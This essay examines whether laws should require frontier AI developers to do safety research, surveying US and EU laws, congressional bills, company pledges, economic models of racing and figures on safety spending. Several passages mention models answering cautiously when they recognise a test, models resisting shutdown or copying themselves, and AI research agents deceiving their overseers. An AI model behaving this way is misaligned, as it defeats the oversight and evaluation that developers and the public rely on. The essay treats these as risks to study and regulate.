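# Mandatory safety research by frontier AI developers: how much, in which areas, and who chooses the methods

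## What a research mandate is and what the law requires now

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. A research mandate legally requires these companies to do safety research or pay others to do it. Safety research is work that produces new knowledge about the risks of AI models or how to reduce those risks. Some researchers and legislators want such a mandate. As of the end of 2026, the main frontier AI laws do not contain one, and most bills under discussion in the United States would not add one.

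Lawmakers usually identify frontier developers by money and by compute, the processing power of AI chips. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is typical. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" developer is one with revenues above $50 million and development spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill counts "security, or evaluation" as development spending along with training, so money spent checking a model for danger counts the same as money spent making it more capable.

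Developers use their compute mainly to run models for customers, to do capability research, and to do safety research. Capability research is meant to make models more able and includes training stronger ones. Safety research needs compute because its experiments involve running and retraining models. The same chips can usually do any of the three, so compute used for one is unavailable for the others. People disagree about where safety research ends and capability research begins.

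Three areas recur in safety research. Alignment research tries to make a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a short list of written principles, then trained it on the rewritten versions, a method they called Constitutional AI. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In 2024, an Anthropic team found that a pattern of activity inside one of its models corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. Evaluation research studies how to measure a model's abilities and tendencies. In 2025, METR, an independent evaluator, timed skilled people on a range of software tasks, then estimated how long a task must take people before a given model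 fails it half the time, a measure that anyone could apply to later models.

### The three choices in a mandate

A research mandate has to specify how much safety research a developer must do, in which areas, and who chooses the methods. The amount could be a share of compute, a sum of money or a number of staff. A minimum share of compute, spending or staff is called a safety floor. The areas could be as broad as "safety" or as narrow as detecting deception from a model's internal activity. The developer, a regulator or another outside body could choose the methods.

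If a law doesn't specify one of these points, the developer decides it. If a statute required developers to spend 10% of research compute on "safety research" and specified nothing else, each company would choose what to study and how. If a regulator instead fixed every step of the procedure, the developer would have nothing left to find out, and the duty would be to run tests rather than do research. Most of the interesting designs fall between these two extremes.

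Several other duties resemble a research mandate. A testing duty requires a developer to test a particular model, even if nobody learns more about how to test models. A disclosure duty requires it to publish or report what it already knows, so a company that has barely studied a risk can comply with a one-page document.

A duty to mitigate is harder to distinguish from a research mandate. It requires the developer to reduce some risk to an acceptable level. If a known technique does that, the developer applies it and does no research. If none does, the developer must invent one or hold the model back, so the duty may lead to research even though it doesn't explicitly require any. Once the current model meets the standard, a duty to mitigate requires nothing more, but a research mandate would still apply, on the reasoning that next year's model may need methods that nobody has yet.

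Finally, a cap on capability research limits how much of that research a developer may do, but it does not require a minimum amount of safety research, as a mandate does. This difference matters in practice because of recent proposals in Congress and in California.

### Four test cases

The definition of safety research depends on the words "new knowledge", which need careful interpretation because almost any test yields a new fact. One workable reading is to count only knowledge that would still be useful if the developer deleted the model the next day.

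A law that required a developer to run a standard bioweapons test on a newly trained model would impose a testing duty. Such a test is a fixed set of questions about making and spreading pathogens. The score is new information and may well decide whether the company releases the model, but it has little further use once the model is retired.

Suppose next that the model recognises those questions as a test and answers more cautiously than it would for a real user. The score is misleading, so the developer's staff design a new test that a model cannot easily tell from ordinary use. What they learn also applies to the next model and, if they publish it, to other companies' models. This work is evaluation research and would count towards a mandate, even though it produces a test.

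Training a product to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but if the company uses an established method, the training makes the product safer without teaching anyone anything general, so it counts as mitigation. The Constitutional AI experiments involved much the same activity, but they were research because they tested whether a new training method worked. A company could truthfully describe much of its routine product training as either mitigation or research, which matters once a legal quota depends on the description.

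The last case is a developer that pays a university to study its model. This counts, since a mandate covers research that a developer funds as well as research it carries out. The academics, rather than the developer, will choose the methods unless the contract says otherwise. But if the university's staff only run the standard bioweapons test for a fee, the work doesn't count, because it is testing rather than research.

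### Laws already passed

Three American states have passed broad laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the three broad laws with other state bills, the European Union's code of practice and two sets of industry commitments. The four duties it finds in all of them are to write a safety framework, assess a model's risks, mitigate those risks, and publish the framework (with redactions if necessary), so research is not a duty common to them all.

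SB 53 aims to increase knowledge about AI risks without requiring developers to do research. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it draws on "industry-consensus best practices" and how it uses outside assessors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own risk practices, has them disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives public bodies the means to check it. This is meant to generate more evidence for future policy. But the law covers only evidence that companies already have or that their own practices produce, and it sets no minimum for how much more they must look for. SB 53 does mention research where it assigns the state to set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for "research and innovation that benefits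 the public".

The California, New York and Illinois laws differ mainly in how they treat outside evaluation. CSIS found that legislators in California and New York considered requiring it but removed the requirement before the final text, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept a binding audit requirement, but an auditor who checks compliance has no duty to improve the science behind a company's framework, and may only discover that the company has ignored it. A research mandate would require more of developers than the evaluations two legislatures declined to require, which suggests it would be hard to pass.

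In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and its safety and security chapter sets out in detail how to assess and mitigate risks. In one of the chapter's recitals, the signatories recognise that the chapter should encourage providers to advance the state of the art in safety, but a recital creates no obligation of its own. Because the Act refers to the "state of the art", a developer has to adopt better tests as they appear, but it can wait for somebody else to invent them.

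The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the closest that US federal policy comes to naming research areas. According to CSIS, it calls on the government to "invest in AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs". The plan places no requirements on developers' budgets, and few details have emerged about how the administration will carry it out.

### Bills and drafts in Congress

Congress has passed no frontier AI law. Four proposals from 2026 show what its members have had in front of them.

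The FRONTIER Act, in its July version, would require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they do. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors, also lists transparency reports on new models, reporting of safety incidents, and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. None of these provisions requires a developer to do research. The closest provisions apply to independent verification organisations, the licensed outside bodies that would assess the very largest developers. An applicant for a licence would have to explain how its benchmarks and methods will "keep pace with technological and organizational changes in frontier model development", and an organisation could lose its licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. These provisions come close to requiring evaluation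 research, but they apply to the verifiers, who could also comply by adopting methods developed by others.

Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. The July version would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, according to her 19 November summary, state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. This would help states that want to mandate research, although they could arguably have done so even under the July wording, which did not list research among its three subjects.

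Two stronger proposals came out in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service), and three members of the House released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies, hold models to government-set safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The comparison lists no research duty in any of the three bills. SAFE AI could still lead to research, as a duty to mitigate does, if the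 government set a safety standard that no known method meets.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish the results, submit to independent evaluation and "maintain a robust security programme", a company spokesperson told AFP in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), also lists safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports. The policy framework behind the draft, which the summary also describes, would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Research spending would therefore help determine which developers the law covers, but the law would not specify what that spending is for.

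Safety advocates reacted with hostility to the draft, and the company said it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a collection of reactions by the blogger thezvi, the lawyer Charlie Bullock calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but notes that it contains almost no rulemaking power, while FRONTIER's is very strong. FRONTIER tells a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. This matters for research because an agency with that power might one day ask for a research plan, if the courts agreed that the statute allowed it. Without that power, Congress would have to pass another law to require one.

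The table shows what comes closest to a research duty in each of the eight texts. Based on the provisions and summaries above, none of these texts requires a developer to do or fund research.

| Law or proposal | Status, early December 2026 | Nearest approach to a research duty | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Framework must cover use of "industry-consensus best practices" | Disclosure |
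| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Developer says whether it used an outside evaluator | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audit | Checking compliance |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | Testing with the best available methods |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, under revision | Methods must "keep pace with technological and organizational changes" | A duty on outside verifiers |
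| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Approval before release | A condition on release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" | A cap, beside binding safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, under revision | Developers must "test the most powerful models" | Testing and disclosure |

The table omits one American arrangement because its terms were secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the Trump administration has been reviewing new models under a framework that it had not published by mid-October, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered. It is also unknown whether the administration asks developers to do any research under it.

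The main safety groups have not pressed for a mandate either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports, wrote to Senate leaders in September with the minimum they would accept in a federal law. They asked for binding standards set by government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They also mentioned other worthwhile measures, such as whistleblower protections, but neither list included research by developers. This may reflect priorities more than opposition, since a letter about minimum terms leaves out a great deal. The notable exception among legislators is the California state senator Josh Becker, whose bill directly addresses the amount of research.

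### Voluntary pledges

Companies promised research voluntarily before the law addressed it, and in plainer terms. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the Biden White House that they would advance AI safety research, including work on interpretability and robustness against misuse. They also promised to prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The pledge named some areas and left the methods to the companies. Because it set no amount of research, outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its word.

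The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which CSIS counts among the lightest of the frameworks it compared, repeated the promise about societal risks. The signatories, eventually 20 companies, also said they would keep investing in their ability to assess risks, set thresholds and make mitigations work. A company could hardly do that for long without some research, but the commitments again set no required amount.

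The most prominent American pledge of 2026 focuses instead on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has four layers of controls: monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

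The accord commits each company to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This requires knowing how to measure alignment, which is itself a research problem, and the four layers don't make anyone responsible for solving it. The companies will also meet to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". These meetings might lead to shared research, or only to a write-up of what the companies already do.

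The accord leaves nearly all questions of method open. It names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), it carries no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the pact "morally binding". The White House has since followed up on one point, with a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The accord also acknowledges that its steps may one day become law. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats are about to take control of Congress, while Trump remains hostile to anything that might hinder the industry. If Congress enacted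 the accord as it stands, the law would impose duties to monitor and to audit.

Between 2023 and 2026, the emphasis of the companies' promises shifted from research towards checking. One plausible reason is that models began to cause security incidents, and companies can respond to an incident faster with an audit than with a research programme.

### California's recommendations and the cap on AI-run research

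In November 2026 the outgoing governor of California, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that go further than any law in the table. The state's Government Operations Agency developed them with the emergency services office and four outside experts. Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours who argues for even stronger rules, describes them in detail. The recommendations would require every large developer to meet binding safety standards and admit evaluators licensed by the state. They would also cut the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to two, and let the state order a shutdown if danger were imminent and the company had not acted.

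Part of the shutdown plan might require research. Companies would have to investigate how a shutdown could fail, including cases where the model resists or copies itself elsewhere, and build a kill switch that their own models cannot compromise. Existing engineering may not be enough to do this for a very capable model, so a company that took the duty seriously would need to study the problem. But the duty is still to achieve a result, so a developer that could satisfy the evaluator with known techniques would not have to do anything more.

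Two further recommendations concern compute. Developers would report every quarter how they allocate it, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do essentially all the work of building their successors and progress becomes too fast for anyone to supervise.

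Such a cap differs from a research mandate, though the two are easy to confuse because both regulate how a developer divides its compute. A hypothetical developer uses 60 of its 100 units of compute to serve customers, 30 for capability research and 10 for safety research. AI systems run 20 of the 30 capability units. If the state limits AI-run research to 5 units, the developer has 15 to use elsewhere. It can sell them to customers or give them to human researchers working on a stronger model, and the cap doesn't require it to move any to safety research. The cap could even cut into safety research. If AI systems also run 5 of the 10 safety units, and the law counts that work as "AI research", those 5 units use up the whole allowance.

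A safety research mandate adds to what is known about controlling AI capabilities, but it may not slow their growth. If the law required 20 units of safety research, the developer could take the extra 10 from serving customers, or buy more chips, and continue its capability research as before. A cap slows the growth of capabilities but may not add to knowledge about controlling them, so someone worried about both problems would want a cap and a mandate.

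The same holds for delays. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei also said that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic chose to use its delay for safety work, but a compulsory wait would let each developer decide how to use the time.

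None of California's recommendations is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the plan, but Wiblin notes that the cap was not among the parts he singled out. For supporters of a research mandate, the quarterly reports may be more useful than the cap, because a safety research floor set as a share of compute would need the same figures, with safety research listed separately. The figures would also need a definition of safety research that is hard to evade, because companies would be tempted to relabel other work to meet the floor. Wiblin warns of a similar problem with the cap, which companies could avoid by relabelling AI research as something else.

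## Why firms may do too little safety research, and whether compulsion is the remedy

The argument for a research mandate has five premises:

1. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to rivals and the public rather than to the firm that pays for it.
2. Competition punishes a firm that diverts resources to safety research.
3. Developers currently do too little of it.
4. More money, compute and staff would make AI models safer.
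5. A legal duty would achieve this better than tax credits, liability, insurance or grants.

A critic can accept some of these and reject others. For example, someone who thinks safety research mainly lacks good ideas may agree that firms underinvest but still expect little from forcing them to spend more.

### Who gains from safety research

A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to people or firms that did not pay for it. If a developer finds a way to tell from a model's internal activity that the model is lying, and publishes the method, every rival can use it. The discovery also has a fixed cost, because it takes the same work whether one company uses the result or ten do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists spillovers and upfront fixed costs among the reasons the AI industry supplies too little safety research. Trout works for a company that insures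 AI risks, so he may have a commercial interest in which remedy is chosen.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Two developers, A and B, could fund any of three safety projects, each costing $10 million. Both can use the results of any project, and doing the same project twice adds nothing.

| Project | Gain to each developer | Gain to the public | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
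| Reducing factual errors in answers | $12m | $8m | $32m |
| Catching models that cheat on assigned tasks | $6m | $6m | $18m |
| Testing whether future models would resist shutdown | $3m | $9m | $15m |

All three projects are worth more than they cost. Left alone, A would pay only for the work on factual errors, and would rather B paid for it. Neither developer would fund the work on cheating alone, because it costs $10 million and each would gain only $6 million. Together they would gain $12 million, so they could solve this with a contract to split the cost. No such contract would produce the shutdown research, because the developers' joint gain of $6 million is below the cost and the public is not a party to the contract.

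Many people in the industry would say that developers already pay for safety research because safe products sell. Dario Amodei has made this case for Anthropic, telling Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). The history of chatbots supports him. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for. Developers don't need a law to make them do more work of that kind.

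But customers mostly pay to avoid harms that they would notice and suffer themselves. A company that buys a coding assistant cares whether the code works, but has little reason to pay extra for research on whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. It also doesn't pay for research on models that don't exist yet, or on what a new model might do inside the developer's offices before its release.

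Customers also can't reward developers for safety they can't observe, and they can't tell whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Anthropic told investors in the draft prospectus for its share sale that this possibility is a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess its models, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Trout similarly argues that market pressure already encourages firms to prevent accidents that hurt a product's buyers, but does much less to prevent catastrophes that hurt everyone else. The spillover argument is therefore strong for research on catastrophic risks, future models and hidden failures, but weak for research on product reliability. A mandate that accepted any kind of safety research could end up requiring work that customers were already funding.

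### What competition adds

Suppose now that spending $10 million on safety leaves A with less to spend on improving its model, so it loses $4 million of business to B. The project on factual errors, which used to earn A $2 million, now loses it $2 million, so neither developer funds even that project. If a rule made both pay $5 million towards it at the same time, neither would fall behind and each would come out $7 million ahead.

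Economists have built several models of this race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates one that Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016. In that model, precautions slow a firm down and so lower its score, the firm with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Cutting precautions improves a firm's chance of winning and encourages its rivals to cut theirs.

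In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

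In the same model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because the firms put some of the extra resources into safety. Limits on chips could therefore make the outcome less safe in such a market. A research mandate avoids this particular problem because it changes how firms divide their resources, not the total.

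*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three developers that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger that their models escape human control. Each counts only its own part of the danger that its speed adds. Under one set of assumptions, they take 18 months to go from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that outperforms top human experts in every field. A common limit on capability research, chosen to serve the developers' joint interests, would extend this to 69 months. Most of the haste comes from competition for the prize rather than from ignoring harm to others.

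Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow only part of the way, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. In either model, a promise that the firm can quietly drop would do little, which is an argument for making the commitment legally binding.

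All of these models assume that safety work slows development, and none measures by how much. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), another theoretical paper, makes voluntary restraint look more achievable. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that neither controls. If their models get too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk losing all future profits. The paper compares two simple strategies, and when the danger is high, the only stable one is for the leader to pause and let safety catch up. When the danger is low, both firms race, and in between either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their internal models can do. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, so extra research might help even before anyone applies its results, though it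 never rules out a race.

Companies do sometimes slow down. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, an Indian Express article on the public version of the prospectus from 26 October. The company also held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could hire more safety researchers without dismissing anybody else.

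AI firms find chips harder to get than money. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It also told investors that it must release new models in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" to stay competitive. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone.

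Developers' promises to pause development have weakened as the race has gone on. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report in which outside experts grade developers, traces this change through successive company policies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models outran its precautions. In its 2026 policy, it promises to delay only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Google DeepMind went from saying it "would" put development on hold, to saying it might, to making no commitment. Meta replaced an instruction to stop with one to "Develop with Mitigations". These changes concern pauses rather than research budgets, but they suggest that firms find it hard to keep safety commitments that slow them down.

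### How much safety research firms do now

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a "superalignment" team to do the work. Less than a year later both of the team's leaders had resigned and the company had disbanded it, according to *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

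This episode is good evidence that a company can make a prominent research pledge without building an organisation that lasts long enough to keep it. We cannot infer from it how much alignment research OpenAI does today. The company told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it has several teams working mainly on technical safety, including interpretability and the automation of alignment research. The four years run until mid-2027, so OpenAI could in principle still deliver the compute through other teams, but the pledge gave outsiders no way to check.

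Published papers are easier to count. The Index includes a list that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, compiled up to July 2025 and the Institute extended to the end of May 2026. The list covers work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It excludes capability research, papers on factual errors and the documents that accompany new models.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
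|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the top three and the rest is too large to be an artifact of the counting method. The smaller differences are less informative, because a paper may represent a month of one person's time or a year of a large team's, and the count leaves out work that companies keep secret. OpenAI also began posting unfinished safety research on a blog in December 2025, so a drop in its papers need not mean a drop in its research. And because the list has no matching count of capability research, it can't show what share of a company's effort goes to safety.

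The Index's grades cover much more than research. Seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. On "existential safety", which includes technical research and support for outside researchers, Anthropic and OpenAI got D+, Google DeepMind got D and the other six failed. The experts graded against an absolute standard, such as whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI more capable than people, so a company could work hard on an unsolved problem and still get a poor grade. The Institute relied mainly on what companies chose to publish and could not verify it.

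The Institute's survey also asked each company to list its technical safety research teams and say roughly how many technical staff they had. Five companies replied, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number. It reported "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety. Several of the others described their teams without saying how big they were.

The best spending figures come from Anthropic, but they are incomplete. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's draft prospectus did not state how much the company spends on safety research. In the public version, Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The published breakdown has no separate line for safety.

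Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work in a sample week, 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure comes from the company's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes figures that developers could publish regularly. Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports.

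If that week was typical, and if 6% applies to everything in Tom's Hardware's estimate for training, research and internal use, Anthropic spent roughly $350 million on compute for safety research in six months, or about 4% of all its compute. Both conditions could easily be wrong. For example, Anthropic may have been unusually busy training a new model that week. The figure also excludes salaries, and it comes from the company with the most published safety papers, so the others may do less.

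The figures don't establish how much safety research would be enough. Some prominent researchers have called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but 6% could be enough if the remaining problems were easy or if extra compute wouldn't help solve them. The evidence that 6% is too low is indirect. Firms have the incentives described above, and they admit that important problems remain unsolved. The Institute found no company with a public plan that quantified the risk of losing control of its models. Underinvestment is therefore likely, at least in research on catastrophic risks, but nobody has measured the size of the shortfall.

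### Whether more resources would buy more safety

Anthropic told prospective investors that the returns on its safety investments are currently unclear. If the company that publishes the most on safety can't tell what it gets from that spending, legislators should hesitate before requiring its rivals to spend more.

The supply of skilled people is one limit on safety research. Safety research competes with model development for the same researchers, as Anthropic's draft prospectus acknowledged. If a law obliged every developer to double its safety staff in the same year, they would probably bid up each other's salaries and recruit from universities and public institutes, so some of the increase would only be people changing employers. The supply can grow over several years, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already help by providing mentors for MATS, a programme that trains new safety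 researchers. A requirement that rose gradually would therefore waste less than one that took full effect at once.

A shortage of good ideas is harder to fix. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and instead look for partial methods that help with practical problems. If a law had forced the company to triple its interpretability budget two years earlier, much of the money might have gone into the approach the team later abandoned. But researchers often learn that an approach is unpromising only by trying it, and a larger budget lets them try several at once.

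Economic models of safety spending have to assume some rate of diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the normal rate of safety learning would occur without dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. If a developer quadruples that share from 5% to 20%, the second half doubles, so overall learning is only 1.5 times as fast.

Even this modest acceleration matters in the model because knowledge accumulates. A year of learning at the 5% share cuts all later danger to about 36% of what it would have been, and a year at a 25% share cuts it to about 19%. When Gan imposes a 25% share on all three racing developers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. The 75% is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not an estimate of the real risk. The result also depends on the rate of learning Gan assumes,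 so it is a fair guide to the value of more research only if that rate is about right.

The effects of requiring more safety research depend on where the compute comes from. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), considers a regulator that wants more safety research from a single developer but limits how much service customers may lose. If the developer takes the compute from capability research rather than from customers, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but delays better products.

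Whether taking compute from customers or from capability research harms customers less depends on how many of the chips customers could use once capability research is finished. In Gan's main scenario, if customers could use more than about 37% of those chips immediately, delay harms them enough that they should give up some compute now. Below that level, capability research should contribute as well. If research takes more than about 64% of a developer's compute, cutting it causes less delay, so taking compute from capability research harms customers less even if they could use every chip it frees. Gan places one frontier developer above that level, based on its 2026 accounts. Taking the compute from customers, and spending more of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the main scenario and from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous one. These benefits again follow from assumed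 returns to research.

AI systems that do research may ease the shortage of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of its model Claude worked on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. Success was measured by how much of a performance gap they closed. They closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

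That is about $22 per hour of agent work. If agents can do a large share of safety research at that price, a developer can turn compute into research without hiring many more people. A minimum level of safety compute would then look more useful than it did when people had to run every experiment. By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to the company's own measure.

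The demonstration had a numerical score, however, so the agents could tell which ideas were working. Much of the most important safety research is hard because no such score exists. For example, there is no agreed measure of whether a model would stay honest in a situation that its developers can't recreate. Untrustworthy agents may also produce misleading results. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic accepts in its safety policy that AI systems will do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and that their capacity for deception could undermine that analysis.

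Agents speed up capability research too. If safety received a fixed percentage of research resources, safety research would grow with the total, but it would not catch up with capability research unless it gained more from automation. Extra resources would probably make AI somewhat safer now, and more so as agents improve, with the surest gains in research whose success is measurable.

### The alternatives to a mandate

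Public grants are the most direct way to pay for research that no company would fund. In the example with developers A and B, a government could spend $10 million on the shutdown project and society would gain $15 million. It would not matter that rivals share the benefit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project to fund independent alignment research worldwide, and OpenAI committed $7.5 million to it in February 2026.

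Grants work well for theory, new kinds of evaluation and experiments on models that anyone can download, but they help much less when the research requires an unreleased frontier model. Anthropic usually gives outside safety researchers $1,000 of credit for its ordinary models, and reserves deeper access for what it calls "a very limited number" of testing partnerships. An academic with a generous grant still can't retrain the company's newest model to find out what caused an unwanted behavior. The sums are also small. OpenAI's contribution is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in half a year. Taxpayers could provide more, or a levy could make the industry pay.

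A tax credit would leave the research inside the companies, where the models are. ARI proposes a credit worth 25% of a company's qualifying spending. To qualify, the company must spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions where security requires them), and keep a public policy explaining how it manages risk as its models grow more capable. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

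In the example, the credit would lower the cost of each project from $10 million to $7.5 million. A would then earn $500,000 from the project on factual errors, even after losing business to B, but the other two projects would still not be worth doing for A. A credit works only for research that a company was almost willing to do already, because the company still pays three-quarters of the cost.

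ARI's list of eight qualifying areas includes alignment and interpretability, but also data privacy and human–AI collaboration, where customers already reward good work. A company could therefore collect the tax credit without doing any research on catastrophic risk. Companies must spend more than they did the year before, which stops them from claiming for research at their usual level but also leaves a company with a large, steady programme with nothing. A developer with no taxable profit would have little use for the credit unless it could claim it as a refund or save it for later. The publication rule is the strongest part of the design, since findings that stay secret can't help anyone else.

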